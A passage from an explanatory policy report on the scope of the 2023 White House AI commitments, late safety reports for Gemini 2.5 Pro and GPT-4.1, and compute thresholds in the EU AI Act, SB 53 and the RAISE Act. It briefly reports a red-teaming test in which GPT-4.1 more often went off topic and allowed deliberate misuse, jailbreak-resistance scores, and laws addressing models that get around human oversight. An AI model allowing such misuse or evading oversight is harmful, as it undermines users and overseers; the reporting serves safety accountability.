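OpenAI faced a similar complaint about Deep Research, an AI research tool it launched in February 2025. According to TIME, the tool's safety report also came out 22 days after the release, so the complaint was only about the delay. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. If Google broke the reporting promise by publishing three weeks late, then OpenAI did too, provided Deep Research was in scope.

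### The British letter was about other promises

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the August letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed in connection with an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The letter did not accuse Google of breaking the White House commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defense secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights.

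PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* lists two of the Seoul promises. In one, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the other, they agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in the assessment. PauseAI argued that Google had broken the first promise in spirit and had violated the actual terms of the second.

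The same facts lead to different results under the two sets of promises:

| Complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro | White House commitments (July text) | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety report on the day of release | Arguable breach, because the text sets no deadline | PauseAI alleges a breach of the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment |
| First model card had little on safety tests | Likely breach until Google published the missing results | Companies also promised transparency about risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive information |
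| Google didn't say whether governments had tested the model | No specific promise to say so | Strongest case for a breach |
| The UK's AI Security Institute got the model only after release | No promise of access for governments | Weaker case, because companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |

The last complaint became stronger in August, when Google told TIME that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model but received it only after 25 March. The July text requires companies to draw on "independent domain experts" for red-teaming, but those experts don't have to work for a government. Google said it was meeting all its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

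In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. The same two provisions in the White House text would have ruled out the "experimental" defense and supplied the missing deadline.

### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" defense

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no separate system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". This claim was about the model's power, so it was much closer to the scope clause than anything Google had said.

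The first version of OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-4.5 contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI removed from an updated version, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. OpenAI published the card despite that description, but treated the same description of GPT-4.1 as a reason not to report.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that no law required a system card and each company could decide when to publish one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more important, since a more sophisticated model could pose greater risks.

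An outside test gave some support to Woodside's concern. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. Using instructions SplxAI had written for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The result partly reflects the old instructions, because SplxAI got better results after writing new ones based on OpenAI's advice. Writing them took four to five hours, and the researchers expected many businesses to reuse their existing instructions instead.

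### What was OpenAI relying on?

OpenAI relied on both its own safety policy and the scope clause, but it did not describe the clause as part of a promise to the White House. The evidence comes from CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, for which a reporter asked OpenAI to clarify its position.

A spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for severe dangers that the company had just revised, and to a 2023 blog post on AI governance. The cited passage of the framework covers any new deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an earlier safeguards report has not addressed. CyberScoop quoted the words "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" from the blog post.

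Those words are from the July scope clause, and the post was almost certainly *Moving AI governance forward*, in which OpenAI reproduced the White House list. The clause limits only what the companies promised, though CyberScoop described it as a statement about where OpenAI would concentrate its safety testing. It contains no advice against testing or reporting on other models. OpenAI could therefore cite it to show that it was not obliged to publish a report on GPT-4.1, but not as a reason for withholding one.

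The two documents also set different tests. The clause's test is how a model ranks against others, while the framework's is whether the model might have become dangerous in a way that OpenAI had not yet dealt with. A model that ranks fifth could still cross a danger threshold. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o to be below its thresholds, but GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report outsiders couldn't tell whether it was below them too.

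OpenAI's most public explanation came in May, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", as Windows Central reported. This didn't closely match either the July or the September text. He compared the model with another OpenAI model, as the September text does, but OpenAI had signed the July text.

### GPT-4.1 under the three tests

*Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives the company's own figures comparing the model with others it had already released.

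| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% |

If the clause's "frontier" is fixed at its 2023 level, GPT-4.1 was in scope. It beat the original GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, and on GPQA it scored well above Claude 3 Opus, which had already overtaken GPT-4.

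Under the moving reading, GPT-4.1 was out of scope. It trailed o1 on math, science and general knowledge. Its best results in the table were in software, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both reported higher scores there. GPT-4.1 set a record on a test of understanding long videos, but that isn't enough to make it more powerful overall.

GPT-4.1 was also out of scope if the baseline is OpenAI's own models, because o1 was stronger overall. OpenAI had produced o3 by then too, since it released that model two days later.

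OpenAI's use of the clause therefore makes sense only on the moving reading. On the fixed reading, the sentence its spokesperson cited as a reason for not publishing a system card would have brought GPT-4.1 within the reporting promise. OpenAI's argument is useful evidence of how one signatory understood the clause in 2025. It is weaker evidence of what the companies and the White House meant in 2023, because by 2025 OpenAI had an interest in how the clause was read.

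If the fixed reading is right, OpenAI would have needed another defense, and the word "significant" doesn't provide a good one, because the company called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". At first only developers could use the model, through OpenAI's programming interface, but they could offer it to the public in products they built on it.

OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May, starting with paying users. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, also became the default replacement for GPT-4o mini, including for free users. The smaller model scored 87.5% on MMLU, slightly above the original GPT-4, so it was probably also in scope on the fixed reading. It was clearly out of scope on the other two, even though it had a much larger audience.

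On the same day, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test scores for its models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on refusing unsafe requests and 0.96 on resisting people's attempts to get around its safeguards. It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to such attempts, which eWeek described as worse than the scores of o3 and GPT-4o mini.

These figures, published a month after the release, include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests, which are part of what the reporting promise requires. The scores that eWeek listed don't cover dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, or the model's effects on fairness and bias. If GPT-4.1 was in scope, the hub only partly remedied the breach.

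### Later disputes

Other complaints in 2025 did not depend on the scope clause. Critics faulted Meta's Llama 4 model card for being about as short as Google's first one, which is an objection to its content. TIME noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published no safety report for Grok 4, released that July. But xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so it couldn't have broken them, however powerful its model was.

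By 2026 critics could rely on a California AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had published a system card this time, and the dispute was about safeguards. The company argued that its framework required extra safeguards only for a model that combined a high risk of hacking with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability.

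That argument resembles the one over GPT-4.1, except that critics were now alleging a breach of law. OpenAI again said that its model fell outside the group to which a duty applied. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on substitute tests, so, as with "overall more powerful", it was applying an uncertain measure to its own product.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made another complaint under the California law, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over AI, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

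## How have later commitments and laws drawn the line?

The California law behind the 2026 complaints against OpenAI applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how they compare with other models. Other texts written since July 2023 still compare a model with the best ones available, though some have a lower threshold than the scope clause did. A federal program begun in 2026 relies on a secret test of hacking ability.

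To compare these rules, suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue releases a general-purpose language model in late 2026 but keeps the weights private. The model is slightly weaker than the industry leader and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would reach this total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took a little more, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

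The July text covers the example model only if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, since any model close to the leader of 2026 is far stronger than GPT-4 was then. If the frontier moves as new models are released, the example is out of scope because another model is ahead of it.

### From "exceed" to "match or exceed"

Five days after signing the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing. Their announcement (Anthropic, 2023) defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition is close to the scope clause if the clause's frontier is taken to move as models improve, but it omits the clause's example.

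The founders presumably meant the definition loosely, because it was awkward as a membership rule. The Forum admitted only organizations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, but four companies can't all have more capable models than everyone else. A model also becomes an "existing" model as soon as it is finished, so it's hard to see how any company could stay qualified for long.

The Forum has since changed its definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now says a frontier model must outperform all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made this wider than the state of the art so that more organizations could contribute. The baseline still rises as models improve, but it lags the leaders by a year. The example therefore qualifies unless the leader has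 been in wide use for a year. The definition only determines who can join the Forum, so a model that meets it doesn't acquire any safety duties.

The British government had already adopted a wider definition for its AI summit in November 2023. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the day's most advanced models. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, though the scope clause had exempted those models a few months earlier.

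The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, use nearly the same words as the White House scope clause. The full text, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". All seven of the July 2023 signatories agreed to the Seoul commitments, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group.

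The word "match" in the Seoul text matters most to a company in second place. On the moving reading of the July text, such a company could release one strong model after another without owing a report, as Inflection did. The Seoul text covers the company once it matches the leading models. Meta described Llama 3.1 405B, released two months after the summit, as "competitive with" the leading models. By that description, the Seoul text covers the model, while the July text on the moving reading does not.

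The Seoul text probably covers the example, although someone could argue that a model slightly weaker than the leader doesn't match it. If "match" required identical scores, the word would add almost nothing. The text also refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, so a model level with the second or third best should count. However, the text sets no margin and, like the July text, leaves unclear how to compare two models' power.

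The Seoul companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight promises of 2023 almost item by item. A company that signed in July 2023 therefore accepted much the same duties again in 2024, for a wider group of models. But the new list is shorter and vaguer. Its line on public reporting doesn't mention the results of adversarial tests, but the July text does.

OpenAI had agreed to the wider Seoul definition almost a year before it cited the July clause in the dispute over GPT-4.1. The Seoul definition might not have changed the outcome, because GPT-4.1 scored 26 points below OpenAI's o1 on competition math, and OpenAI could have argued that it therefore did not match o1.

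The Seoul text has no exemption for models already on sale, and it commits companies to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before release. It also asked each company to publish a safety framework. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four more companies had joined by December 2025 and that twelve companies had published such policies. Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments are voluntary.

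### Thresholds in numbers

Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead defined the models it covered by their danger, such as whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. It also set an interim threshold so that the government had a rule it could apply at once. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order required reports to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

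The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this category. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, much as in the Seoul text. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission and can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

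California's SB 53 draws the line by training compute and revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller ones must provide a basic report on each new frontier model, but the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

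The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies both tests. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Models already on the market | Models used only internally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
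| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Covered | Covered, including planned training |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Duties for these models began in August 2025 | Covered, but those released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Mostly not covered |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the main duties | In effect since January 2026 | Covered, but no new report unless the company substantially modifies the model | Covered |
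| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Covered |

The dates for the two state laws come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's website.

The state laws go further than the 2023 promises on internal models. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of a frontier model, including the risk that it gets around human oversight. In California, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the public learns less about an internal model than about a released one.

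SB 53 also sets a deadline, which the July text lacked. A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" making a new frontier model available to others. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the threshold and the law had been in effect, a three-week delay would have violated it. Google might have cited an exception for giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a release to all its free users hardly fits that exception.

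The example model falls outside both state laws because its training compute is less than a third of their threshold. The company's revenue does not change this, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In Europe, the same model is presumed to pose systemic risk because its compute is three times the threshold there. The company could point out that a rival is slightly ahead, but that alone is unlikely to persuade the Commission that the model is safe.

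Further training could change the result in the United States. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If the company spent another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

### What a fixed number misses

A compute threshold has a great practical advantage over "overall more powerful" because a company can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross it. In 2025 comments on a draft report about frontier AI for California, the legal research group LawAI called compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommended combining it with other tools, especially tests of what a model can do.

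The main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. A dangerous ability that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. The first model to have the ability would be above California's threshold, but a 2028 model with the same ability could fall below it.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how much efficiency can matter. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the European threshold, yet the model performed close to GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests.

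A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies far behind the leaders will train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. The July clause has the same problem if its frontier is read as fixed.

Distillation is a further problem because a small model can inherit ability from a larger one that used much more compute. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that New York's original bill addressed this by also covering a smaller model with similar capabilities if its compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this provision. Neither state's law now clearly counts the teacher's training compute toward the total for a student model trained from scratch. The EU Act's preamble counts compute used to generate artificial training data, which includes the compute for running the teacher but not obviously the compute for training it.

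Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Google's Deep Think mode works this way. The extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. Two products with identical weights could therefore have the same legal status despite very different abilities.

### Updating the number or testing the model

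Policymakers expected the thresholds to become outdated. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, but Trump revoked the order before the department had replaced the interim threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

California gave its officials less power. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's new AI office can write rules to carry out the act and recommend amendments, but the act doesn't expressly let it change the threshold. These limits protect companies from sudden changes, but the laws may fall behind because AI can change a lot in a year.

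SB 53 also sets out criteria for the department to use in judging a definition. Companies should be able to work out early, preferably before training, whether they are covered. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but outsiders often can't verify the result because many companies keep their figures secret. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain whether GPT-4.1 would have been above California's threshold.

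Tests of ability are closer to what people worry about, but a company can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still relies on them. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out advanced hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The program is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a licensing requirement.

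Under such a test, the example model could be covered if it is good enough at hacking, even though it isn't the leading model. It could also be exempt despite being dangerous in biology. The company can ask the government for a decision during development, but it can't check that decision against a public standard.

The program that followed again used an undefined comparison. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that the unpublished framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models, so a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the only kind of release that can't be reversed. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October that the framework was still not public and that it was unclear which models it covered.

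Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the hacking tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so developers know whether to expect a review.

The remaining option is to choose which developers to cover instead of which models. California's revenue test does this only in part, because a company must first train a model above the compute threshold. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that such companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may then require new legislation. A rule based on the developer alone would cover every important model from a rich company, including the example, but would miss a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model.

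| Text | What it measures | Baseline or threshold | Is the example covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July text, moving reading | Overall power | Best released model | No |
| July text, fixed reading | Overall power | Best models of July 2023 | Yes |
| September text | Overall power | The company's own best model | Yes, if it beats that model |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Capabilities | Must exceed the most advanced models | No |
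| Frontier Model Forum, current | Benchmarks or high-risk abilities | Models in wide use for 12 months | Yes, if the leader is newer than that |
| Seoul commitments | Capabilities | Must match or exceed the most advanced models | Probably |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | 10²⁶ | No |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, then capabilities | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
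| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Training compute, then revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Classified | Unknown |

### Did any of these rules end the 2023 commitments?

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. That sentence doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether the eight promises expire together or one at a time.

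Biden's order was the first candidate to replace the commitments. It required some companies to tell the government about their red-teaming results and how they protected model weights, which overlaps with two of the promises, but it didn't require them to report to the public or offer bounties. People at the time also still treated the commitments as current. The UK government listed the "US Voluntary Commitments" among "other existing commitments" in a press release about the Seoul summit, and Apple signed the US commitments two months later. Any claim the order had to replace them ended when it was revoked.

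The Seoul commitments and Trump's 2026 order are voluntary, so neither is a regulation in the relevant sense.

The EU AI Act comes closer to replacing the 2023 commitments. It requires companies to test the most capable models, manage their risks and secure them against theft, and it has rules on marking AI-made content. However, it doesn't require the kind of public safety report that companies promised in 2023. It is also doubtful that companies making a promise to the White House meant European law to release them from it in the United States.

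SB 53, an American law, comes closest to the 2023 commitments on public reporting and weight security. But it doesn't require bounties, watermarks or research on bias and privacy, and its assessments cover only catastrophic risks. So if the eight promises expire together, SB 53 hasn't ended them.

A company could still argue that its reporting promise expired in January 2026, when California's reporting duty began. That would leave a gap for the example model. On the fixed reading, the July text requires a report on it, but SB 53 doesn't because the model is below 10²⁶ operations. More plausibly, a promise expires, at most, for the models that the new rule covers, since it would be odd for a law to end a promise about models it doesn't cover.

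On that view, the commitments still stand in most respects, though they cannot be enforced in practice and the administration that obtained them has left office.

A federal law could change this and also remove the state laws. The December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A House draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

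The Senate draft would be the strongest candidate yet to replace the promises on testing, depending on which models it covered. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thought the elections could lead to a federal standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating similar duties, the 2023 commitments would again be among the few American promises to publish safety reports, and the scope clause would still limit which models they covered.
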